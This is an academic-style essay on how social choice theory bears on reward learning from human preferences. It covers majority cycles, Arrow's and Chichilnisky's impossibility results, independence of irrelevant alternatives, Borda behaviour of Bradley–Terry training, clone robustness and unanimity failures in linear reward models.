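The majority cycle in the running example can occur even when every annotator's utility is linear in a two-dimensional embedding. Let a have the embedding (0, 0), b (1, 0) and c (0, 1). Weights of (−1, −2) give a, b and c utilities of 0, −1 and −2, which is annotator 1's ranking. Weights of (2, 1) give annotator 2's ranking, bca, and weights of (−1, 1) give annotator 3's, cab.

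The same reasoning applies to any set of responses with distinct embeddings that do not all lie on one line. If two pairs share a response and their three responses are not on a line, those responses form a free triple containing both pairs. If the three are on a line, a response off the line forms a free triple with each pair, and the two triples share a pair. When two pairs have no response in common, a third pair that takes one response from each links them. The domain is therefore saturating, and a rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity has a single dictator over all the responses.

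The linear model excludes almost every ranking of a large set of responses. With ten responses in two dimensions, turning θ through a full circle swaps each of the 45 pairs twice, so at most 90 of the 3,628,800 strict rankings can occur. Arrow's theorem still applies, because excluding rankings of ten responses need not exclude any ranking of three of them.

The number of dimensions in the embedding matters less than the number of ways annotators' weights differ. Suppose each annotator's weights are θ₀ + tv, where θ₀ and v are the same for everyone and only the number t varies. A high t might mean a taste for thoroughness. For any two responses, annotators with t above some threshold prefer one, and those below it prefer the other. If the number of annotators is odd, the majority always agrees with the annotator who has the median t, so majority preferences can't form a cycle, even if the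 embedding has thousands of dimensions. But if weights can vary freely in two directions, there are generally free triples, which are sets of three responses that annotators could rank in any order.

A case in Le Breton and Weymark's survey fits this pattern. If alternatives have two qualities and everybody gives both positive weight, people can differ only in the ratio of the weights, and a rule that uses the median ratio satisfies Arrow's conditions. With three qualities, people can differ in two independent ratios, and no rule satisfies all of the conditions.

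Developers might try to avoid cycles by using a coarser embedding. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates the drawback with three responses that form a cycle with two-to-one majorities, as in the running example. An embedding that keeps only one of two features cannot distinguish two of the responses. Together, those two win half of their comparisons with the third, so the cycle disappears from the data as the reward model represents them. But the model must also predict an even split between the two merged responses, although annotators favour one of them by two to one.

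Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error into a part that comes from merging responses and a part that comes from preferences no scores can fit. They tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As the number of dimensions grew, the error from merging shrank and the error from unfittable preferences grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A coarse embedding may therefore predict better, but it removes cycles by ignoring differences that annotators care about.

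### Small changes in preferences

Linear preferences face another obstacle that does not involve IIA. Doubling all of an annotator's weights leaves her ranking unchanged, so only the direction of θ matters. In two dimensions, the possible preferences therefore form a circle if we exclude complete indifference.

In 1980, Graciela Chichilnisky studied rules that take one such direction from each person and return a collective direction. She wanted the rule to be continuous (a small enough change in people's directions changes the result only slightly), anonymous (swapping directions between people doesn't change the result) and unanimous (if everyone has the same direction, that direction is the result). *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox* (2016) gives the general form of her theorem, which is that no such rule exists on a sphere of any dimension. The circle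 is the simplest case, and *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) notes that Chichilnisky analysed it for linear preferences over two collective goods.

Averaging annotators' directions can make the collective direction jump when one annotator's direction changes only slightly. If one annotator's direction is 0° and another's is 170°, the average is 85°. If the second annotator moves to 190°, the average becomes 275°. Her 20° move shifts the collective direction by 170°, and the jump happens as she passes 180°.

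No rule for two annotators can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous. Suppose annotator 1's direction turns once around the circle while annotator 2's stays fixed. Under a continuous rule, the collective direction must return to where it started, so it makes a whole number of turns, p. By anonymity, turning only annotator 2's direction also produces p turns. Turning both together can be continuously deformed into turning one and then the other, so it produces 2p turns. But if both start from the same direction and turn together, unanimity requires exactly one turn, and no whole number p satisfies 2p = 1. For any k ≥ 2 annotators the equation is kp = 1, which also has no whole-number solution.

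*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) recounts that Chichilnisky and Heal showed in 1983 that a rule exists essentially when the space of preferences is contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a single point. An arc is contractible, but a whole circle is not. In *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics*, Chichilnisky describes the requirement as a limit on social diversity. For example, if every annotator gives accuracy positive weight, their directions cannot cancel out, so averaging works.

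Contractibility is not enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. If everyone values three qualities positively, the set of possible weights on them is contractible, and averaging people's weights, with each person's scaled to sum to 1, is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. But Arrow's conditions are still inconsistent there, and averaging violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* derives a topological condition for rankings of finite sets, using a form of monotonicity instead of continuity, so the topological obstacle is not limited to continuous spaces.

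A reward model can return total indifference, which Chichilnisky's framework excludes. In the running example, the three lists of weights average to (0, 0), so all the responses tie. Allowing this outcome avoids the theorem, but the instability behind the theorem remains. Raising annotator 2's first weight from 2 to 2.01 moves b above the other two responses in the averaged ranking, and lowering it to 1.99 moves b below them.

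### How likely are cycles?

Free triples show that cycles are possible, but not that they are common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, proves that if no pair is tied, a reward model can capture a group's preferences exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Capturing the preferences means giving y a higher score than y′ whenever a majority prefers y to y′. If there were a cycle, each response in it would need a score higher than its own. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, remove it and repeat.

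Their other result concerns how often cycles occur. They assume that each annotator independently draws a complete ranking from the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight λ. The annotator picks her first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks her second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely. For a fixed panel of at least three annotators, and weights that stay between two positive bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.)

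With three annotators and equal weights, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18, as before. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples with independent rankings, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 43 per cent. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7 per cent, although most triples can still be free of cycles. A Condorcet winner is also unlikely here. Liu and colleagues show that, with three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

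Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences, but under their own probability model, a reward model can represent the population's preferences exactly. They use the Luce model, in which an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of ln λᵢ and ln λⱼ. Cycles in the majority preference arise because the panel is small. If two responses have weights of 3 and 2, 60 per cent of the population prefers the first. The majority of a three-person panel agrees only about 65 per cent of the time, but the majority of a 1,001-person panel almost always does. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows.

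Adding annotators would not remove a majority cycle if the population consisted of three equal groups with the rankings abc, bca and cab. The Luce model excludes such groups because it assumes that every annotator draws from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues also consider arbitrary mixtures of the six rankings of three responses, which allow for groups. In a simulation, about 6 per cent of the possible mixtures produced a cycle, but this figure does not estimate how often real populations have one.

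The same five researchers defend standard training in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They argue that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can fail to give a Condorcet winner the highest score, because usually no more than one annotator judges each comparison. Every recorded preference is then all or nothing, and the reward model puts a Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one. If several annotators judge a pair, the researchers recommend recording only the majority's choice. Training then implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat.

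This is consistent with the earlier paper, because one result is that no scores can represent a cycle and the other is that training finds a winner when there is one. But with one annotator per pair, the "majority" is a single person, so the data can look consistent even when the group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose that annotator 2 of the running example compares a with b, annotator 1 compares b with c, and annotator 3 compares a with c. The recorded winners are b, b and c, so b looks like a Condorcet winner, although two of the three annotators prefer a to b. Assigning the pairs differently could make a or c the apparent winner, or record the cycle.

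### Cycles in real data

The closest measurement of how people judge generated material is for images. In *TASTE* (2026), designers ranked AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, with 80 sets of rankings per criterion. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1 per cent of sets. The observed rate was at or below that level on all nine criteria, and significantly below it on four. *TASTE* attributes this to a weak shared ordering with individual noise, and rules out disagreement between factions. But a low cycle rate does not rule out factions. Two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, because the larger one wins every pair. Majority voting can therefore be consistent despite deep polarisation, but it then always sides with the same group.

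Several other studies count cycles among whole AI systems rather than among responses. *Close and Sort* (2026) uses ten AI judges' evaluations of language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It divides 42 entries into six groups of seven with similar ability and builds 400 preference profiles for each group. Between 29.5 and 40.25 per cent of the profiles were cyclic. However, seven systems contain 35 triples, and a single cycle makes a profile cyclic. Matching the systems by ability also makes close contests, and hence cycles, more likely.

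*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, looks for cycles among language models in each subject of a standard knowledge test, and concludes that they are widespread. It counts a subject if any three of six measures yield a cycle, so the result shows that cycles exist but gives little evidence of how frequent they are. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on a single dataset of 253 items, but predicts that cycles are more likely with more models, or with models and tasks that vary more.

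Even a recorded cycle may be a mistake rather than a real disagreement. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and suggests that most of the cycles were noise. These improvements are weak evidence for that, because deleting one side of a real disagreement also makes training data more consistent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to clean preference data, lists both noise and disagreement as sources of cycles. They commonly appear among near ties between answers that differ in style, but also in subjective tasks and where groups of annotators have conflicting preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a method on cycles it constructed by switching criteria between comparisons, so its datasets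 don't show how often cycles arise naturally.

None of these studies measures how often a panel of people produces a cycle over three text responses to the same prompt. Ordinary RLHF data cannot settle the question if only one person judges each pair. A direct test would need large panels, with the same people ranking at least three responses to each of many prompts. With three annotators per prompt, random rankings would produce cycles 5.6 per cent of the time, so we could not tell from a similar rate in real data whether people disagreed in a cyclic way.

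## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives mean when the menu is generated?

People's preferences over text are not reliably structured enough to rule out cycles, so a method that ranks responses has to break one of Arrow's other conditions, usually independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Conitzer and colleagues likewise conclude from decades of research on Arrow's theorem that a method for combining rankings can avoid dictators, ruling groups and people with vetoes only if the collective order of two alternatives depends partly on preferences about other alternatives. How much this matters for generated text depends on what IIA means, and researchers use the name for at least three conditions.

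### Three conditions that share a name

Arrow's IIA keeps the set of responses fixed. If people change their views of other responses but not how they rank two responses, x and y, against each other, the collective order of x and y must stay the same.

A second condition applies when the menu shrinks but people's rankings stay fixed. If a rule picks *a* from a menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, and *b* becomes unavailable, the rule should still pick *a*. Le Breton and Weymark call the general version Arrow's choice axiom. If any of the original menu's winners remain in the smaller menu, the smaller menu's winners must be exactly those that remain.

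The third condition, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, concerns how people choose rather than how a rule combines their choices. It requires the ratio between the shares of people who choose x and y to be the same in every menu that contains both. If twice as many people choose x as y from one such menu, twice as many must do so from all the others.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same | Standard reward learning |
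|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | Rankings of other responses | The collective order of x and y | Violates it |
| Arrow's choice axiom | The menu, which shrinks | The winners, if any remain | A finished reward model satisfies it, but refitting on the smaller menu can violate it |
| Luce's condition | The menu | The ratio between the shares choosing x and y | Assumes that annotators satisfy it |

The entry for the choice axiom is mixed because a developer can use a points rule such as Borda's in two ways. The first is to score eight responses once and pick the highest scorer among those still available. This satisfies the choice axiom, but the choice between two remaining responses depends on how people ranked the unavailable ones. The second is to recalculate the points for each menu. The choice then depends only on how people ranked the responses in the menu, which Le Breton and Weymark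 call independence of infeasible alternatives. However, removing a losing response can change the winner, which violates the choice axiom.

If people can have any rankings and any finite set can be a menu, then any rule that satisfies the choice axiom, independence of infeasible alternatives and unanimity is a dictatorship. The choice axiom ensures that the rule's choices follow a ranking, which its choices between pairs reveal. For menus of two, independence of infeasible alternatives amounts to IIA, so Arrow's theorem applies to that ranking.

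Experiments often test the choice axiom but call it IIA. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained by RLHF on synthetic preferences between two options, R and B, almost never produced R. When the data also included a third option, G, the policy produced R almost every time. The paper reports this as a violation of IIA, but the experiment changed the menu, so it tested the choice axiom.

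### Luce's condition and near-synonyms

The Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to larger menus by making the share of people who choose y proportional to exp r(y). The ratio of any two shares then depends only on their two scores, so the model satisfies Luce's condition.

People choosing between texts do not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows this with "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at somebody's favourite pet. Suppose half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. Half then choose "dog" from a menu of "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" with one half, but a model that assumes independence and gives all three words equal scores predicts one third for each.

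This mistake can make training favour what the minority wants. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators want one type of answer and 40 per cent want another, and every menu has two answers of the majority's type and one of the minority's. If the majority splits evenly between its two answers, the three answers receive 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the choices. The scores that fit these shares put the minority's answer ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If each menu instead has one answer of each type, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, and the majority's answer leads by about 0.41.

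Xu and colleagues calculate when this happens for randomly sampled menus. Suppose each menu has four responses and 80 per cent of sampled responses are the type the majority prefers. A majority smaller than about 66 per cent then loses, and with enough data the trained policy produces only the type the minority prefers. The threshold rises as the base model gets better at writing what the majority wants, because the majority's votes are then spread over more responses. For menus of two, the threshold is exactly one half, so the problem disappears.

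They found the same effect in a reward model trained on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4, used in place of human annotators, preferred GPT-4's fuller answers to GPT-3.5's shorter ones about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on one answer from each system picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests. When the training menus had three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent, because the three GPT-4 answers split 70 per cent of the choices, about 23 per cent each, while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30 per cent.

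Standard reward learning mostly avoids this problem because it uses pairwise comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that when annotators rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. Direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model, also avoids the problem when it uses pairs.

Inclusive learning, a method meant to make the policy reflect diverse preferences, fails even with pairs, because it treats the probability of each text as its score. Suppose the majority's idea has 10 equivalent wordings, the minority's has m, and 60 per cent of people prefer the majority's idea. The method makes each wording of the majority's idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the minority's, so the majority's idea has a total probability of 15/(15 + m). That is the intended 60 per cent when m is 10, but only 13 per cent when m is 100. Xu and colleagues expect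 a bias towards longer answers, because a long answer has more possible wordings.

### Why a Bradley–Terry reward ranks by Borda score

Using only pairs avoids most of the trouble with Luce's condition, but Arrow's IIA still fails. For a given prompt, let D be the distribution from which the developer samples responses, and let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is its average share against a random response:

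Borda(y) = average of p(y, z) over z drawn from D

If D is uniform over a short list and each response ties with itself, this gives the same order as the points rule.

Now suppose the developer knows these shares exactly and can give each response any score. Let s(y, z) be the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for y against z. Training minimises a loss, which for this pair is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

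Raising r(y) slightly changes this loss at the rate s − p, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum, no small change in r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must average to zero over the responses that y meets:

average of s(y, z) over z drawn from D = Borda(y)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, because every response faces the same D. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, derive a version with the usual penalty on large rewards, and the penalty does not change the order of the responses.

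The order does depend on D. Take the three annotators with rankings abc, bca and cab. If the model is equally likely to write each response, all three Borda scores are 50 per cent. If it writes b 60 per cent of the time and a and c 20 per cent each, the scores are about 57 per cent for a, 50 for b and 43 for c. Response a comes first because two of the three annotators prefer it to b, the response the model writes most often. If c were the most common response, b would come first, and if a were the most common, c would come first.

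None of these changes involves anyone's preferences. A social welfare function takes only a profile as input, so each choice of D in effect gives a different social welfare function. In this idealised setting, each of these functions violates IIA but satisfies Arrow's other conditions. Unanimity can also fail once responses share parameters. The base model may also influence the result twice, because it often supplies the responses being compared and it sets the probabilities that training adjusts. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with the response's Borda score.

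### Copies of the same answer

Suppose 55 people rank response A above B and 45 rank B above A. The Borda count puts A first, by 55 points to 45. The model then produces B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Response | Points from 55 people (A, B, B′) | Points from 45 people (B, B′, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| B′ | 0 | 45 | 45 |

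Adding B′ moves B ahead of A, because B beats B′ by 100 votes to 0 while A beats it by only 55 to 45. A still beats B by 55 to 45.

Social choice theorists call alternatives like B and B′ clones. A language model produces them all the time by paraphrasing, whereas cloning a candidate in an election requires another person willing to stand. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's output tends to cluster around a few ideas and styles, so the number of versions of an answer in the sample reflects the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences.

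The reversal above happens because everyone agrees that B is better than B′. If each group split evenly between them, A would have 110 points and B and B′ 95 each, so A would stay ahead. But exact copies can still change the order of other responses. In the example with three annotators, adding two identical copies of b has the same effect as sampling b three times as often and moves a into first place.

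### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose that reward learning should be robust to approximate clones. For a given set of responses and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that when a response within ε of an existing one is added, the two receive scores within δ of each other and no existing score moves by more than δ. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this test, which assumes that the data match the population's true preferences both before and after the addition.

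Their alternative weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. Each response is a point in an embedding space, and the developer chooses a region S of that space to stand for all possible responses. The weight of a response y is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response. Training then multiplies each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses.

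For example, let S be a square with sides of length 1 and put responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original keeps 0.025. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the original's 0.375, and the other two responses fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones if there is a limit to how fast any annotator's reward can change with distance in the embedding. If a, b and c start with equal weights, copies of b share b's third of the total weight, and the three-way tie remains.

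However, the theorem does not cover the example with 55 and 45 people, because it assumes that annotators choose almost at random between nearly identical responses, and everyone in the example prefers B to B′. If A has half the weight and B and B′ have a quarter each, the weighted Borda scores are 0.525 for A and 0.6 for B, so B still wins. Weighting corrects for how often an idea appears in the sample, but it does not necessarily correct for a copy with a small flaw that everybody notices, such as a spelling mistake.

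Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the method with the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, adding clones moved the highest average reward from romance to art, but under weighted training the averages barely changed. They draw no conclusion about how common such distortions are. Each description appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

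The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between texts. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates what the standard loss would be if the data covered S evenly. The method therefore replaces the language model's sampling distribution with a uniform distribution over a region of embedding space, which is itself a choice. Doubling the scale of the horizontal axis in the square example changes the first three weights from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to about 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28, although the texts are the same. An embedding might also place a sentence in favour of closing the city centre to cars very close to the same sentence with "not" added, in which case the method would treat two opposite answers as near-duplicates.

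### Menus that are continuous regions

Le Breton and Weymark describe a setting in which the choice axiom and independence of infeasible alternatives no longer conflict. Each response is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as length and formality, and every menu is a compact region with an interior. A compact region is bounded and includes its edge. In two dimensions, a region has an interior if it contains a disc, however small, so a filled circle has one but a line does not.

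If people have Euclidean preferences, we can find someone's ideal point from how she ranks the responses in a small disc, even if the point lies far outside the disc. Responses in the disc that she likes equally form an arc of a circle centred on her ideal point, so lines drawn at right angles to the arc from two of its points meet there. Two people who rank the responses in the disc identically must therefore rank all responses identically.

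The same is true of analytic preferences, provided that people always want more of every quality. Roughly, an analytic preference has a utility function that can be written as a power series near every point, and two such preferences that agree on how to rank a small region must agree on the whole space.

Independence of infeasible alternatives requires a rule to choose the same responses from a menu whenever two profiles agree on that menu. In this setting, two different profiles never agree on a whole menu, so the condition has no effect, and a rule can use people's preferences over the entire space without violating it. For example, a rule can choose whatever in the menu is closest to the average of everyone's ideal points. This rule satisfies the choice axiom because it applies one fixed ranking to every menu. It also treats people equally, and it never chooses a response if another one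 in the menu is better for some people and worse for nobody.

A finite sample of responses has no interior, because it consists of separate points. For each pair of sampled responses, the line halfway between them separates the people who prefer one from those who prefer the other. With eight responses, these lines divide the space into a finite number of regions, and everyone whose ideal point lies in the same region ranks all eight identically. Different profiles can therefore contain the same rankings of a finite menu, so independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) matters again. If every finite set can be a menu, the earlier argument turns the choices into a ranking that satisfies IIA, and the impossibility for Euclidean preferences applies again.

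Sampling more responses makes these regions smaller, but the menu still has no interior. Even the set of all finite strings would have none, because it is countable and any disc contains uncountably many points.

Avoiding menus of two does not solve the problem either. Le Breton and Weymark cite Campbell's result that, for standard economic preferences over public goods, Arrow's conditions on choices are inconsistent if the menus include all sets of k and k + 1 alternatives, for some k of at least 2. A developer who always sampled exactly eight responses would satisfy the choice axiom, but only because no menu would contain a smaller menu.

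### Is it reasonable to give up IIA?

The usual argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates this with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump first, 35 per cent Kasich and 25 per cent Rubio, and Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump. Trump wins on first choices because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich, even though 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump.

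Maskin argues that IIA is stricter than necessary to prevent this, and that it stops a rule from accounting for how strongly people feel. His weaker condition, modified IIA, lets the collective order of x and y depend on how each person ranks them and on how many alternatives each person places between them. Borda satisfies modified IIA because the number of places between x and y determines the difference in the points each person gives them. With a continuum of voters, Maskin proves that Borda is the only social welfare function on an unrestricted domain that satisfies modified IIA and five mild conditions: equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of alternatives, responsiveness to changes in preferences, continuity, and a form of consistency between groups of voters.

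*Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finitely many voters, replacing continuity with a new axiom. The consistency condition is necessary, since a different rule, devised by Gabriel Gendler and described by Maskin, satisfies all the other conditions.

There is a statistical reason to count the alternatives in between. Suppose an observer knows someone's ranking of x, y and z but cannot otherwise tell the three apart, so any utilities they might have are equally likely in any order. The expected gap in utility between x and y is then larger if z lies between them than if it does not. Maskin illustrates this with the same profile as the clone example. The 45 people put B′ between B and A, which suggests a strong preference for B over A. The 55 people put nothing between A and B, which suggests a weaker preference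 for A over B. On this reading, Borda is right to choose B.

This inference fails if B′ is a paraphrase of B, because anyone who prefers B to A will probably rank B′ between them, whether the preference is strong or weak. Maskin's assumption holds before the responses exist, because independent samples from the same model are interchangeable until somebody reads them. So averaged over many menus, a response ranked between two others is evidence of a stronger preference. But a developer can read the responses, and would lose information by ignoring that two of them clearly say the same thing.

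Modified IIA prevents spoilers only in a narrow sense. Maskin calls a candidate a spoiler if moving it from the bottom of everyone's ranking to the top of some people's rankings makes another candidate lose. B′ changes the result from the middle of people's rankings and helps the response it resembles, so it falls outside this definition. Procaccia and colleagues want robustness against accidental duplication and deliberate manipulation. Someone who could add responses to the comparison data could promote a favourite by adding slightly worse versions of it.

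Sampling also changes what the Borda rule counts. If an annotator prefers x to y, she adds to x's lead the probability that a new sample would fall between them in her ranking, plus half the combined probability of drawing x or y. Reward learning therefore measures the strength of her preference by how much of the model's typical output she would rank between the two responses. This measure is reasonable, if rough, when the sample is varied, but when the sample is full of paraphrases it mostly reflects what the model tends to generate. When some responses are more likely than others, the rule does not satisfy even modified IIA, because that condition counts every response in between equally.

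The case for giving up Arrow's IIA is strong, because any reasonable way of combining rankings has to violate it and preferences about other responses can contain useful information. Halpern and colleagues also credit Borda with favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, although critics object that this rewards blandness. None of these arguments justifies letting the result depend on how many versions of an answer the model happened to write. A developer could reduce that dependence by comparing every response with a fixed and varied reference set, but somebody would have to decide what belongs in the set.

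Rules that start from majority contests avoid some of this difficulty. If a rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, it picks A in the clone example with or without B′, however many more paraphrases of B the model writes. The price is that it ignores how strongly people feel, and it needs some other way to choose when majorities form a cycle. (One such way, the maximal lottery, is unaffected by exact copies but can change when the copies are only approximate.)

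## What changes when one reward model must score every prompt and response?

The result that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by Borda score assumes that each response's score can be set freely. In a real reward model, a single function with a fixed number of parameters scores every response, including the many that annotators never judged, so changing a parameter to raise one response's score changes many other scores too. Halpern and colleagues point out that this coupling can break guarantees that the same training method offers when scores can be set freely.

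One such guarantee is unanimity, which requires that a response every annotator prefers to another get the higher reward. Large groups of annotators rarely all agree, but a rule that overrides them when they do ignores the clearest signal they can give. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply the condition to written principles instead of people, so a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another should get the higher reward.

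### Unanimity for responses nobody has judged

In their version of unanimity for unseen responses, Dai and Fleisig assume linear preferences, so that person i, with weights θᵢ, values a prompt and response with embedding a at θᵢ · a. A scoring rule f is ε-unanimous if the following holds for every a and a′:

if θᵢ · (a − a′) > ε for every person i, then f(a) − f(a′) > ε

"Every person" includes people who never annotated anything. The margin ε lets the rule ignore preferences too slight to matter. Setting ε to zero gives ordinary unanimity.

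This definition is easier to satisfy for unseen people than for unseen responses. If everyone in the population prefers a to a′, so does everyone in any sample of it, so a rule that respects the sample's unanimous judgments also respects the population's unanimous judgments about the same responses. Unseen responses are harder because the sample has not judged them.

If f is linear with weights θ, ε is zero, and at least one change to a response would please everybody, then f is unanimous exactly when θ can be formed by multiplying each person's weights by a nonnegative number and adding the results, with at least one of those numbers positive. The average of everyone's weights meets this condition. But developers don't observe people's weights, only their choices between particular responses.

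### How a linear reward model can overrule everyone

Suppose an embedding represents each response by two numbers, its accuracy and its warmth. Two annotators care only about accuracy, and a third cares only about warmth. They compare three responses, P at (3, −5), Q at (2, −3) and R at (0, 0). From best to worst, the first two annotators rank them PQR, and the third ranks them RQP.

If the annotators compare every pair, Bradley–Terry training gives P a score of about 0.94, Q 0.47 and R 0. The only linear weights that produce these scores are −0.47 for accuracy and −0.47 for warmth. An unseen response, R′, at (1, 1) is more accurate and warmer than R, so all three annotators would prefer it to R, but it scores −0.94. The reward model penalises both qualities although no annotator dislikes either. In the training data, every gain in accuracy comes with a larger loss of warmth, so the annotators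 never judged a response that improves on another in both ways.

Adding R′ to the comparisons solves the problem only if R′ differs enough from R. When R′ is at (0.01, 0.01), it scores above R. When R′ is at (0.001, 0.001), the fitted weights are about 0.005 and −0.17, and R′ still scores below R, even though all three annotators have ranked all four responses and agree that R′ is better. Any moderate weights give R and R′ almost the same score, so putting them in the wrong order barely increases the training loss.

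In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge and colleagues prove that such failures occur for a broad class of losses. Let ℓ(t) be the penalty when the response an annotator likes less scores t points higher than the one she prefers. The theorem covers every ℓ that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This includes three common choices, the Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge losses. For each such loss, there are responses and annotators with linear preferences for which training reverses a unanimous judgment, even if every annotator ranks every response.

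Their proof uses six responses in two dimensions, three of which are near-copies of the other three. Nasipuri and colleagues note that one set of weights in the proof is wrong but easy to correct. Hollender and Kraiczy show that four responses are enough, as in the example above.

The same construction violates a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, this condition requires the reward model to produce that ranking. In the example, two of the three annotators rank the responses P, Q, R′, R. Weights of 1 for accuracy and 0 for warmth would produce this ranking, but training puts R above R′.

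Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how large the weights can grow. A large gap in score between two responses is penalized if some annotators prefer the lower-scoring one, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons then have more influence if they are common or if the two responses are far apart in the embedding. A unanimous judgment about two similar responses may have almost no influence.

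In the four-response example, R′ scores only about 0.0002 below R, so the error would hardly affect the trained policy. It would also usually fall within Dai and Fleisig's margin, since no annotator values R′ more than 0.001 above R. But a linear model makes the same error on a larger scale for unseen responses. With the same weights, a response at (1, 1) scores about 0.17 below R, although every annotator values it one point above R.

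Arrow's theorem does not explain these failures. Like the Borda rule, Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted scores violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but satisfies unanimity. Unanimity fails only because rewards are restricted to be linear.

Unanimity can fail even with one annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the developer limits the size of the weights, a common precaution against overfitting. In one version, the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1) and she compares responses at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). She prefers the third to the second. If the learned weights must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.06), which ranks the second above the third. Comparisons with the first response determine most of the fit because it is much further from the other two than they are from each other.

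### Restoring unanimity

Xiao and colleagues recommended recording only the majority's verdict on each pair for rewards with free scores, but this does not solve the problem for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues show that it secures pairwise majority consistency for essentially any sensible loss, but that no linear rule using only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one verdict. That verdict may be unanimous, because the rule has no information to distinguish a unanimous majority from a narrow one.

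Their alternative is called "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity. It counts each response's majority wins, as the Copeland rule does, and fills the collective ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most wins among those that some linear reward could put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous judgment. This rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if most annotators do, and a response in first place never loses it because an annotator ranks it higher.

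To use this rule, the developer needs only the majority verdicts and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and can estimate both from samples. But the guarantee covers only responses on the list. In the example, the rule returns the ranking P, Q, R′, R, which weights of 1 and −0.9 also produce. Those weights would rank an unseen response at (0.1, 1) below R, although all three annotators would prefer it to R.

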